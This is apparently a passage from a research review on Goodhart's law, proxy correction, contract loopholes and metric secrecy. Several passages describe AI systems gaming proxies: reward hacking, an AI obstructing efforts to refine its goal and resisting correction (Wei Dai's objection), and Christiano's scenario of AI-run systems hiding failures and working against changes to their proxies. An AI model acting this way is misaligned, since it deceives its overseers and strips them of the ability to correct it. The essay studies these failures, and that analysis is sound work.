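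The robot can also learn from the way its designers make mistakes. Suppose they first say that they value one object in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, and stop there, although in hindsight they always value one in three. The robot can notice that they keep underestimating and go straight to one in three. This raises the expected penalty for an unknown object from 1.7 to 3.3, so a two-turn detour becomes worth making.

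This can work only for an agent whose goal is to do what the designer wants. Armstrong points out that in the usual Goodhart problem, the agent has its own interests and may already know what the designer wants. The typist understands the firm's purpose when she retypes old letters, and explaining it more fully wouldn't change how much she is paid for each exploit.

Even a willing agent has to work out which class of errors a correction covers. A penalty for giving people heroin is consistent with a ban on illegal drugs, on all drugs, or on changing people's moods without their consent. Further corrections narrow this down, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves that under certain assumptions an agent needs only a limited number of them.

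In this model, a human has hidden values that stay the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. Each task also has a known goal, such as parking the car. The AI makes a mistake when its choice falls short of the best one by more than a small amount ε, and the human then shows it what they would have done. The AI represents the values still possible as an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) in d dimensions and acts on the values at its center. Each demonstration cuts away half of the ellipsoid, and the AI draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. With ten dimensions, the new ellipsoid has at least 4.4% less volume. The number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), however many tasks follow and even if an adversary chooses them.

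So a correction in one task prevents mistakes in others. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) apply a similar idea in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They learn a correction to a faulty reward from human comparisons of an AI's behavior, and suggest that correcting the reward in only a few situations may be enough. But the limit on mistakes in Amin and colleagues' model assumes that the human's real values are among the possibilities the AI starts with, and that the AI knows every feature of the world those values concern. The programmers in the happiness example would have had to include brain alteration, or a feature that covers it, before anyone had thought of it.

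Abram Demski makes this point against Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). An AI that is unsure of its goal will usually maximize an average of candidate goals, weighted by how likely each is to be right. If every candidate is somewhat wrong, the average is somewhat wrong too. It may withstand more optimization than any single candidate, but Demski sees no reason it should withstand an unlimited amount.

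Including the true goal among the candidates isn't enough either if its weight is low. Suppose each candidate goal scores plans from 0 to 1, the true goal has a weight of 0.4, and the wrong ones share the other 0.6. A plan that scores 1 on every wrong goal and 0 on the true one gets a weighted total of 0.6. A plan with the opposite scores gets 0.4, so the AI prefers the first. Only a weight above one half is certain to prevent this. Demski accepts that the true goal would probably overlap with other plausible candidates, which makes such a conflict less likely.

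In reply, Armstrong says that the calculation assumes that the true goal's value rises roughly in line with resources. If losing one crucial thing would be disastrous, and the AI knows that people's values work this way, it will avoid plans that risk the loss. A one-in-ten chance of running over something worth 100 would count against a plan as much as ten extra turns. This seems right to me, but the AI needs to know in advance which kinds of loss would be disastrous. Learning from its designers' past errors, as in the one-in-three example, helps mostly with errors that recur. It offers less protection in extreme cases that have rarely come up, which a strong optimizer is likely to reach.

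In the comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai asks how the AI could discover that its designers had been wrongly certain of something, such as when they tell it with no room for doubt that some kind of computation has no value, but it is really very harmful. Armstrong answers that the general proposal is "more aspirational" and that his main point is that Goodhart's law can be beaten in some circumstances. Dai also objects that an AI with a permanently vague goal might waste enormous resources on things people don't want, and might obstruct attempts to make the goal more precise. Armstrong would accept some waste to avoid a worse failure. That doesn't answer the objection about obstruction, which matters more here because an AI that resists correction has ended the process by which it was supposed to learn.

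### When the designer can't keep up

In the typist example, the firm can always tell that an exploit is worthless once it sees one. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a future in which designers gradually lose this ability. AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, but does less for goals such as helping someone live a good life. A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security. Eventually it would do this by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

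Christiano argues that people will cope for a while by noticing such problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. As the systems become more complex, finding the right correction will become too hard for people, so they will hand that job to AI as well. But someone will then have to judge the corrections, using another easily measured result. If the police force's overseers choose reforms by how safe people say they feel, a reform that hides crime better will look like a success. Eventually, the many systems that benefit from the existing proxies will also work against large-scale attempts to change them.

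The stopping condition doesn't account for a designer who uses a second proxy to decide whether the gaming has stopped. That designer will stop correcting when the second proxy looks good, even if the agent's most rewarding exploit still works. Christiano presents the scenario as a forecast and gives no data on how quickly corrections would fall behind.

Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano in the comments, thinks a long period of slow decline is unlikely. He expects that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to undo damage such as the manipulation caused by maximizing clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost all control. Shulman and Christiano disagree partly about whether the ability to check AI systems improves as fast as the systems do. Christiano's median expectation is that people will solve the problem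 well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the essay describes what might happen if they don't.

### Updating a proxy that leaves something out

A designer can also correct a proxy by changing what it rewards instead of banning particular actions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this succeeds. In their model, the designer cares about L attributes of the world but can include only J of them in the proxy (J < L). Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. An AI system, called the robot, keeps raising the proxy as far as resources allow.

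One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true value of 16. The proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. If the system increases these by drawing evenly on diversity and well-being, the true value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and diversity and well-being are at zero.

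Whenever the process settles, the robot has pushed every attribute outside the proxy to its minimum, because until then it could trade some of that attribute for more of a rewarded one. The damage in the example is limited, since the resource limit keeps every attribute between −10 and 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the conditions under which the damage has no limit: pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns are a typical cause of unlimited damage.

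For example, suppose revenue and well-being always add up to zero, and the total loss is 2^(−revenue) + 2^(−well-being), so each unit taken from an attribute doubles the loss from it. If revenue starts at −3 and well-being at 3, the loss is about 8.1. As a robot raises revenue, the loss first falls to 2, when both attributes are at zero. It then rises, returning to 8.1 when revenue reaches 3 and exceeding 1,000 when revenue reaches 10, even though revenue has improved at every step.

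In the worst case, the designer can't prevent this by updating the proxy at regular intervals. A robot could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first update, so the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces other attributes only as much as it must to raise the rewarded ones. The designer rewards the J attributes that currently add the most true value per unit of resources, and updates the list as the world changes. Each step then improves the true value, provided the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates.

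The recommendation example shows why checking early matters. A designer who checks when all four attributes are at 5 can stop the robot at the best possible value, 20. If the first check comes when revenue and engagement have reached 7, diversity and well-being are down to 1 and the true value is back to 16. The designer must also still be able to change the proxy, which the programmers in the happiness example eventually could not do.

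These updates can end before the true value reaches its maximum. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 3 and well-being is at 8.5, for a true value of 17.5. The designer wants the robot to trade some well-being for the other three, but can reward only two attributes. If the proxy rewards revenue and engagement, the robot may take resources from diversity instead of well-being, which doesn't raise the true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer can reach the maximum by also requiring the robot to leave all attributes outside the proxy unchanged. At each step, the designer rewards the most and least valuable attributes, such as revenue and well-being here, in proportion to their true value. The robot can then only make trades between them that raise the true value. They acknowledge that building a robot that meets both requirements would be difficult.

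Repeatedly updating a proxy has had partial success. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that retraining an AI system's learned reward over several rounds reduced over-optimization, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

The model also assumes that the designer can reward whichever attributes matter most at the moment. If the recommendation system started with revenue and engagement at 7 and diversity and well-being at 1, the right correction would be to reward diversity and well-being. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure, and designers usually leave attributes out of a proxy for that reason. A designer who could measure these two attributes well enough to reward them would probably have included them in the proxy from the start.

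## Why do loopholes that were closed open again?

In the examples so far, designers keep each correction in force, even if the agent finds a way around it. But designers can also drop a safeguard that works. In Jehiel and Newman's model, they do so repeatedly, even though each one reasons correctly, because new designers see no cheating while the safeguard is working.

### A cheap contract or a safe one

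In the model, each designer employs one agent on a project that yields R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs the agent e²/2. The designer can't base pay on effort, so the contract pays a wage w only if the project succeeds.

Suppose first that the agent has no way to cheat. The agent maximizes w·e − e²/2, so it chooses e = w. The designer's expected profit is then w(R − w), which is largest when the wage is half of R. If R is 0.8, the best wage is 0.4 and the profit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

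Now suppose the agent can also cheat, by putting effort into something worth α per unit to the agent and nothing to the designer. A unit of effort is equally hard for the agent either way, so the agent puts all of it wherever the return is higher. If α is 0.7, cheating returns more than a wage of 0.4, so the project never succeeds and the designer earns nothing.

The designer can prevent this by raising the wage to 0.7, which leaves a profit of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Alternatively, the designer can keep the wage at 0.4 and add a clause that prohibits the cheating. If monitoring the agent to enforce the clause costs 0.04, the profit is 0.12, so the clause is the better safeguard here.

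Designers in this model know what cheating would look like, but not whether it is possible in their line of business. A designer earns 0.12 with the clause in either case. With the cheap contract that omits it, the designer earns 0.16 if cheating is impossible and nothing if it is possible. A designer should leave the clause out when the probability that cheating is impossible exceeds 0.12/0.16, or 75%. Compromising on a wage between 0.4 and 0.7 does no better, because it costs more without stopping any cheating.

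### Why half the contracts have loopholes

Each designer starts as an apprentice and watches one earlier agent, picked at random. The apprentice sees whether that agent cheats but doesn't see the contract. Suppose apprentices who see cheating later include the clause, and the others leave it out.

If cheating is possible and a share x of current contracts lack the clause, then a share x of apprentices see cheating and close the loophole. The other 1 − x see an honest agent and reopen it by offering the cheap contract, which omits the clause. The share of contracts with loopholes stays constant only if x = 1 − x, so it must be one half. If every apprentice watches their own predecessor's firm, each firm alternates between including the clause and omitting it.

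An apprentice who has seen one honest agent has good reason to leave the clause out. Suppose designers start 70% confident that cheating is impossible. In 700 of 1,000 such cases, it is impossible, and the apprentice always sees an honest agent. In the other 300, half the apprentices see an honest agent because the contract they are watching has the clause. Apprentices therefore see an honest agent in 850 cases, and cheating is impossible in 700 of those. That makes the apprentice 82% confident, which is above the 75% needed to drop the clause. Any starting confidence above 60% also ends up above 75%.

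In this model, the designers who saw cheating remember it but have no reason to tell their successors. Jehiel and Newman suggest that a firm that hires managers from successful rivals may be disappointed, since those managers may have worked only where a good contract prevented the cheating. A manager from a firm that failed might be a safer choice.

Loopholes last longer when agents are slow to find them. If an agent who could cheat discovers how only half the time, the share of contracts with loopholes rises from one half to two thirds. Some designers drop the clause that closes the loophole and suffer no harm, so the apprentices watching them don't learn that dropping it is dangerous.

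### Paying for safeguards nobody needs

The model has another equilibrium, which Jehiel and Newman call "bureaucratic", in which every designer includes the clause. Agents then never cheat, whether or not they could, so apprentices can't learn from watching them whether cheating is possible. Apprentices who start out less than 75% confident that cheating is impossible stay that way, and include the clause when they become designers. If cheating is impossible, each designer wastes 0.04 by including it.

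If starting confidence is between 60% and 75%, either equilibrium can occur. An agent's honesty is evidence that cheating is impossible only if some other designers have left the clause out, because if they had all included it, the agent would have been honest anyway.

In this range, designers do better on average in the equilibrium with loopholes. At 70% confidence, they earn 0.16 in the 70% of cases where cheating is impossible. In the other 30%, half of them earn 0.12 and half earn nothing. Their average is 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.13, compared with 0.12 when everyone includes the clause. Agents also prefer this equilibrium, because their wage is the same and some of them get to cheat.

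This result assumes that cheating harms the designer only through lost output. If each case of cheating also did more than about 0.067 of damage to the designer, the advantage would disappear, and apprentices who had seen only honest agents would keep the clause. But designers would ignore any damage to outsiders, such as a firm's customers, and would go on dropping the clause even if the total harm far exceeded their savings.

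A single designer could end the bureaucratic equilibrium by leaving out the clause as an experiment and publishing the result. At 70% confidence, the designer would earn 0.112 on average instead of 0.12. That is a small loss in exchange for information that every later designer could use, but the designer who runs the experiment bears the whole loss.

### What would break the cycle

Apprentices who watch more agents are more likely to see cheating. If each apprentice watches k agents, the chance of seeing no cheating is (1 − x)^k. The share of contracts with loopholes is constant when x = (1 − x)^k. The table uses the same profits as before.

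| Agents watched | Share of contracts with loopholes, if cheating is possible | Starting confidence needed | Average profit at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 53% | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 42% | 0.139 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 24% | 0.144 |

Loopholes become rarer as apprentices watch more agents, but even with 20 observations each, one contract in nine still has a loophole. The third column shows why they never quite disappear. Twenty honest agents are much more convincing than one, so even a designer who first thought cheating was probably possible will drop the clause after seeing them. Jehiel and Newman add that if observations are costly, nobody will make many, because once loopholes are rare, one more is unlikely to reveal anything.

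The timing of the observations also matters. Suppose designers start out at least 75% confident, and each apprentice watches two agents working at the same time. The share of contracts with loopholes then settles at 38% only if it starts at exactly 38%. If it starts at 30%, it goes to 49%, then 26%, then 55%, and within a dozen generations it swings between almost none and almost all. When loopholes are common, most apprentices see cheating and later include the clause, so the next apprentices see very little cheating and drop the clause.

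At 70% confidence, the swings instead end with all designers including the clause. By the eighth generation, only 6% of contracts have loopholes, so an apprentice would probably see no cheating even if it were possible. From then on, seeing none is too weak as evidence to justify dropping the clause.

Looking further back prevents the swings. If apprentices who are at least 75% confident watch one current agent and learn about one from the previous generation, the share settles at 0.38 from almost any starting point.

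A public record of past cheating would do better still. Designers who knew for certain whether cheating was possible would earn 0.148 on average at 70% confidence, compared with 0.130 when each sees only one agent, so the record would be worth keeping if it cost less than 0.018 per designer. It would also have to stay accurate. The model assumes that the possibility of cheating rarely changes, but where technology changes quickly, an old record could lead designers to keep rules against cheating that no longer happens.

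Letting apprentices read the contracts seems simpler. In the basic model, a designer pays for the clause only after learning that cheating is possible, so an apprentice who sees the clause knows to keep it. Loopholes then disappear, although designers may still be stuck in the bureaucratic equilibrium if their initial confidence is below 75%.

But contracts seldom explain their clauses. In Jehiel and Newman's example, a firm might ban gatherings in the coffee room to stop idle chat, or because there is asbestos in the ceiling. Suppose half of all designers need the ban because of asbestos, whether or not chat is a problem. An apprentice who started out more than 80% confident that chat wasn't a problem would still drop the ban after seeing it in a contract, because asbestos would be a likely enough explanation. If chat was in fact a problem, a third of contracts would have the loophole.

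An apprentice who started only 70% confident would copy the ban instead. This would prevent the loophole but spread the ban to firms with neither problem. In each generation, half the designers introduce the ban because of asbestos, and any apprentice who sees it copies it. If chat is never a problem, the share of firms without the ban halves every generation. Stating the reason beside each clause would avoid both outcomes, because later designers could check whether the reason still applied.

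These results come from a draft of November 2010 marked "preliminary and incomplete". Neither Jehiel's list of papers nor RePEc's *Andrew F. Newman* includes a later version. The abstract of a talk Newman gave in March 2009, on the Tinbergen Institute's website (2009), describes the same cycle but gives more weight to complexity. Designers keep adding clauses until the contract becomes too expensive, then replace it with a simple one that has loopholes. The 2010 draft includes this pattern only in an extension with several kinds of cheating, and omits the proof. The basic result doesn't depend on that extension, and a reader can check it with the arithmetic above. The draft's proof has one slip, where it names the contract with the safeguard instead of the cheap one.

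### Loopholes in loan agreements

The designers in this model can only add or drop a single clause. Real contracts can run to tens of thousands of words, and their clauses affect one another. In 2016, the clothing company J. Crew used a loophole in a loan agreement to move $250 million of trademarks out of its lenders' reach. *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* (Ayotte and Badawi, 2023) examines the case. A loan agreement is a set of rules rather than a metric, but the conflict is similar, with the lenders as the designers and the borrower as the agent.

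The trademarks were part of the collateral, the assets that lenders can claim if a borrower doesn't repay. J. Crew's agreement was 87,000 words long, and its section on investments alone had 21 classes of exceptions. One exception let the company transfer assets to a subsidiary that was still bound by the agreement's restrictions. Another, meant for tax-efficient investment overseas, let that subsidiary transfer them to an "unrestricted" subsidiary, which could pledge them to other creditors. Both exceptions had legitimate uses, but together they allowed a transfer that the lenders had not expected.

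To study how such loopholes arise, Ayotte and Badawi used a genetic algorithm, a computer simulation in which solutions to a problem evolve by selection. They started with 200 random contracts, each with 128 terms specifying what an agent should do in different situations on a 100-square board. A good investment was worth 10 points and a bad one cost 40. The terms couldn't distinguish the two directly, but a bad investment usually lay just east of a good one, so a contract could include terms that exploited this pattern. Over 300 generations, contracts that scored well were more likely to pass on their terms, with occasional random changes.

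Early contracts kept the agent from causing harm by limiting its movement. A typical agent in generation 50 made one good investment and then walked in a small square for the rest of its life. By generation 300, contracts allowed the agent to explore more, and the average score had risen from 9.3 to 21.9. To measure how fragile the contracts were, Ayotte and Badawi changed individual terms to give the agent complete freedom. Over the generations, the number of terms where this caused serious damage increased, as did the damage from the worst change.

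One test removed the term that usually stopped the agent from making a bad investment after it had taken the good one beside it. The resulting loss was 18.5 points in generation 50 and 44.5 in generation 300. Ayotte and Badawi attribute the increase to interactions between terms, because a gap in a safeguard does more harm when other terms let the agent do more. But when they replaced the main term governing movement in the later contracts with the cautious version common in generation 50, the loss was still 38.1 points, so that interaction explains only about a quarter of the increase.

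In this simulation, loopholes come from random changes and untested combinations of terms. Unlike Jehiel and Newman's designers, nobody in it draws conclusions from the absence of cheating, and Ayotte and Badawi leave why loopholes close to future work. Their study does show why reopening a loophole can do more harm than the original did. If designers have relaxed other restrictions because a safeguard was working, removing it leaves them more exposed than they were before they adopted it. Caps help limit the harm. J. Crew could move "only" $250 million because the agreement limited how much it could invest. Ayotte and Badawi point out that risky corporate bonds typically lack such a limit.

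Lenders can leave a loophole open even when they know about it, as they did after the J. Crew deal. In *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, Buccola and Nini (2024) read more than 600 loan contracts signed between January 2016 and June 2022. About half allowed unrestricted subsidiaries, and this share didn't change after the deal became notorious. Clauses that kept important trademarks and other intellectual property out of such subsidiaries became common only from late 2020, after several more companies had used the same method.

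Lenders reacted much faster to another loophole. In June 2020, the mattress maker Serta Simmons offered a bare majority of its lenders new debt that would be repaid before the other lenders' debt, in return for their votes to allow it. The share of loans with terms that would have blocked the deal rose from about 40% before it to about 85% by mid-2022. Buccola and Nini conclude that lenders can close a loophole quickly when they want to, and that many kept allowing unrestricted subsidiaries because the flexibility was worth the risk. But the Serta loophole was also easier to close, because a single clause requiring every lender's consent would stop such a deal, while ruling out a deal like J. Crew's would take a complete ban on unrestricted subsidiaries.

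Others think lenders are failing to protect themselves. According to the Cato Institute's *Debt Contracts*, Choi and colleagues argue in *Swiss Cheese Contracts* (2025) that known loopholes remain in standard loan agreements because professional norms among lawyers have broken down. Octus' *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers* reports that protection against J. Crew's method reached a record high in new bonds and loans in 2025, but suggests that some investors may check only that it is included and pay little attention to how well it works. Counting contracts that contain a safeguard can therefore overstate how many lenders are safe.

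The Serta loophole appeared after lenders had relaxed an older rule. Buccola and Nini explain that loan contracts traditionally prohibited lenders from selling their loans back to the borrower, which incidentally made a deal like Serta's impossible. After the 2008 financial crisis, many contracts began to allow such sales so that borrowers could buy back their debt cheaply. Most of the loans that were already protected in 2020 were protected by accident, because they had kept the old rule. Like the coffee-room ban, the rule had a use that nobody had written down. But this isn't a clear case of forgetting, because there had been no earlier wave of such deals from which lenders could have learned what the rule prevented.

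Evidence from consumer contracts fits the bureaucratic equilibrium better than the loophole cycle. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler tracked changes in sellers' standard contracts over seven years, according to their abstract in Public Citizen's *Dari-Mattiacci & Marotta-Wurgler Paper on How Authors of Standard Form Contracts Learn*. Sellers were more likely to revise terms that gave them a chance to learn, such as a warranty that brings in claims about faulty products. They tended to leave other terms alone, even though these might lose their meaning over time. A seller who learns nothing from a clause may keep it, whereas the designers in the cycle take the lack of trouble as a reason to remove it.

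## Does telling agents how the metric works increase gaming?

Publishing a metric's rules shows agents which actions raise their scores, including ones that shouldn't. In a field experiment in Kenya, disclosure increased the error of a standard scoring rule by 23%. But secrecy also has drawbacks, and agents can often work out a hidden metric from their scores.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of hiding how a metric works from agents back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the exam would cover. U.S. News, by contrast, published the weights behind its rankings of American law schools. Some schools cut their full-time places to raise their students' median test score, or created make-work jobs for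 their own graduates.

### Why uncertainty balances effort

Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which an agent divides effort between tasks. The designer wants effort on two tasks and measures both with some random error. One task is easier for the agent, and only the agent knows which.

Suppose a firm wants its clerks to both type and file letters. For some clerks, filing takes 1.25 times as much effort per unit as typing, and for the rest, the reverse is true. If the firm publishes a single rate for both tasks, every clerk does only the easier one. A clerk who finds typing easier will do both only if filing pays 1.25 times as much as typing. The firm could offer a choice of two contracts, one that pays more for filing and one that pays more for typing, but the clerks who find typing easier would choose the second and only type. Ederer and colleagues prove that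 no published menu of linear contracts (a fixed sum plus a constant rate for each task) gets both kinds of clerk to do both tasks.

Now suppose the firm announces that it will pay for only one task and will toss a coin at the end of the year to decide which. A clerk who only types will get either a large bonus or nothing. Doing some of each makes the bonus more predictable, so a clerk who dislikes risk will file as well, even though filing is harder. The table shows the result for a bonus of 1 per unit. The value to the firm is a weighted average of the two outputs, with the smaller one counting three times as much as the larger.

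| Clerk's risk aversion | Output on easier task | Output on harder task | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

All three clerks bear the same total cost of effort, but the most cautious one divides it almost evenly. A perfectly even split would be worth 0.20.

The firm has to pay more on average to get this balance, because even a clerk who does some of each task faces some risk from the coin toss and will want to be compensated for it. The coin toss also makes measurement errors matter more. When pay depends on both tasks, an unlucky reading on one can offset a lucky reading on the other. When the bonus depends on only one task, it must be larger, and nothing offsets the error. In this example, measurement error adds about two and a half times as much variance to pay as it would if the firm published a rate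 for both tasks that produced the same total effort.

Whether the firm gains overall depends mostly on how much the clerk dislikes risk. With a risk aversion of 4 and modest measurement error, the coin toss earns the firm 0.054, and the best published menu earns 0.041. With a risk aversion of 1, and enough extra measurement error that the clerk dislikes the error as much as before, the published menu still earns 0.041, but even the best-designed lottery earns only about 0.029.

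Ederer and colleagues prove that, if the designer cares enough about balance, the lottery beats every published linear menu in three situations: the agent only slightly prefers one task, the agent is very averse to risk and measurement error is small, or the errors are so small or so similar across the two tasks that averaging them gains little. In each case, the designer does almost as well as if the agent's preference were public. A published contract is better if the designer already knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't cautious enough to do both, or if the designer cares too little about balance.

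This case for secrecy is narrow. It depends on keeping pay linear, since a more complicated published contract could give the clerk the same incentives at lower cost. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such a contract would be hard to describe and understand. The firm also hides very little, since its clerks know both tasks, the size of the bonus and the odds, and lack only the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened yet.

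### Does disclosure do more harm to a good metric or a bad one?

Lenders, employers and government agencies often refuse to explain their scoring systems, saying that people would game them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that this is frequently an excuse. They treat the organisation that runs the system as an agent of the public, with its own reasons to hide bias or poor work. They think disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if the metric is loose enough to leave room for it, people can change what the metric measures, the change is worthwhile for them, and it does not also make them more deserving.

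A good metric seldom meets these conditions. Suppose a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service and looks for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years. Few people without that devotion would volunteer for so long just to get the job. If the charity asked for only ten hours in total, anyone could qualify, but the metric would have been poor from the start.

The exception is a metric that works only by coincidence. If the police identify gang members by who visits the gang's secret hideout, they will make few mistakes until the gang finds out and moves. Cofone and Strandburg consider such cases rare and would require the designer to explain why a metric is this fragile. But a low error rate measured while the metric was secret can't show how it would perform once people knew about it. The designer would need to examine why the metric works, as in the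 volunteering example, or test it on people who know how it works.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that gaming hardly matters when a metric is poor, because the metric already rejects so many deserving people that those who learn to pass may well be correcting its mistakes. For example, a qualified woman might remove signs of her gender from her résumé because a hiring program wrongly marks women down.

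This argument doesn't account for how many people deserve to pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants deserve a loan, and a lender's rule wrongly rejects 40 of them and wrongly accepts 360 of the other 900, for a total of 400 mistakes. If everyone the lender rejects learns how to pass, it corrects 40 mistakes but makes 540 new ones, so the total rises to 900. Gaming can therefore make a poor metric much worse, although the lender might do better to replace the metric than to protect it from gaming.

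Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosing a moderately good metric can do real damage, because it is accurate enough to be worth protecting but still imprecise enough to game. But such a metric also gives many deserving people a reason to correct its mistakes, so Cofone and Strandburg would ask the designer to show that gaming is more likely than correction.

They also argue that disclosure can reduce gaming in the long run. Secrecy lets designers use careless metrics. If outsiders can inspect a metric, they can demand a better one, and a metric that fits its goal more closely is harder to game. They would start by requiring designers to publish error rates for different groups of people, which reveal poor work without showing anyone how to game the metric. An auditor could then inspect the details that would help people cheat.

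This mechanism is plausible, but Cofone and Strandburg make a legal argument and don't measure how often disclosure leads designers to improve a metric. Agents can start gaming as soon as they see the rule, while a better metric takes time, money, and outsiders with enough power to make the designer act. Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret, gameable metric is sometimes the best available, because a metric that is both accurate and hard to game would cost too much.

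### A test with real money in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested disclosure directly. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use, such as how many calls they made and when they sent texts. The app imitated the ones Kenyan lenders use to set credit limits from phone use. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they paid participants for appearing to have certain characteristics. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that the participant had a high income.

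The experiment had three stages. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behavior, which let the researchers learn how phone use related to income, intelligence test scores and overall phone activity. In other weeks, the app paid randomly chosen participants to change one behavior, for example by offering 3 shillings for each text they sent. The researchers used these payments to measure how easily people could change each behavior. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones.

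The researchers then built two kinds of scoring rule. The standard kind used whatever best predicted each characteristic in the weeks without incentives. The other accounted for manipulation by giving less weight to behavior that was easy to change. In the final stage, they randomly assigned participants to a rule and either hid or disclosed it. Those who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed how much different behavior would earn. Everyone had to accept the week's challenge before seeing it, so its content couldn't affect who took part.

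The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over the three characteristics. For comparison, the average payment was about $3.

| Scoring rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 | 23% |
| Built to expect manipulation | $3.80 | $4.31 | 13% |

Both rules became less accurate when participants could see them, but the rule designed to account for manipulation lost less accuracy. After disclosure, its error was 13% lower than the standard rule's.

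Björkegren and colleagues put the cost of transparency at 8% or less by comparing the hidden standard rule, at $4.00, with the disclosed rule built to expect manipulation, at $4.31. This is the right comparison for a lender that now uses a secret standard rule and is deciding whether to switch. But the rule built to expect manipulation was more accurate when hidden, at $3.80, so a lender that could use it in secret would give up 13% by disclosing it.

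The income results also suggest that disclosing a poor metric can do harm. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in participants' incomes, yet disclosure raised the standard rule's error from $3.24 to $3.87.

These figures come from small groups. Each error in the table is based on 216 to 252 weekly observations, and each income figure on fewer than 100. Participants who saw the standard income rule made about 12 more calls a week and sent 16 fewer texts, as the rule encouraged. Those who knew only that they should act like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts, which the rule penalized. None of these four changes was large enough to rule out chance, but their direction makes sense. People who want to game a hidden rule have to guess what it rewards, and these participants seem to have guessed wrong.

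### How long does a secret last?

Participants in Kenya had little time to learn a hidden rule from their payments, but real borrowers have longer. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people said that one of their five main reasons for saving in digital accounts was to increase the amount they could borrow. Agents can also share what they learn. Cofone and Strandburg cite a study of Uber drivers who used online communities to find ways around the company's system, while Uber kept closing the loopholes it discovered.

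*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) explains why a metric is hard to keep secret for long. Agents learn something about what the designer is measuring from each reward. Managers may also leak the metric, especially if their own performance depends on their staff's scores. Secrecy therefore works best for a metric that the designer uses once and then replaces, as schools do with exam questions. Even then, students who know what kinds of question usually come up have an advantage. Secrecy also requires agents to understand the goal without being told the metric. Otherwise the rewards will seem arbitrary and won't motivate them.

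*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) uses a simulation to estimate how quickly agents could learn a hidden rule. Using credit-card fraud data, Geary and Gouk chose one rule from a set and hid the choice from simulated applicants. Each applicant reported whether the rule had accepted them, and 5% of these reports were wrong. At first, the hidden rule did at least as well as the best alternative they tested. After about 100 reports, its accuracy had fallen to what it would have been if everyone had known the rule. Real applicants would probably need more reports, because the simulated ones knew the full set of possible rules and drew perfect inferences from the reports.

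Hiding a rule that agents can partly learn can be worse for the designer than publishing it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a designer who keeps improving a rule, such as a university that publishes its past admission standards but not the current one. If the university published the current standard, applicants who couldn't meet it would have no reason to alter their records, so the university would see their real records and could learn from its mistakes. If it hides the standard, applicants may alter their records to fit an old one, and the university can't tell which of several original records an altered one came from.

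In the worst cases, the number of mistakes the university makes grows in proportion to how many different records applicants could make look the same, or to how long applicants remember old standards. If applicants give each year's standard 90% as much weight as the following year's, the second factor is on the order of ten. These results don't show that secrecy usually backfires, because they describe worst cases and assume that a perfect rule exists for the university to find.

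The designer can also disclose only part of a rule. A lender might tell applicants that it ignores collateral without saying what it does consider. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that partial disclosure is sometimes the most accurate option, while in other cases revealing the whole rule works better than hiding it.

### Publishing the odds

A designer can avoid relying on secrecy by choosing between rules at random for each applicant. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an unqualified applicant, who must spend 0.7 to fake the record that either of two rules requires. Against a single known rule, faking gains the applicant 0.3. If the designer tosses a coin between the two rules, an applicant who fakes one record spends 0.7 for an even chance of acceptance, which is worth only 0.5. Faking both takes 1.4, more than acceptance is worth. The applicant therefore has no reason to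 cheat, even knowing both rules and the odds.

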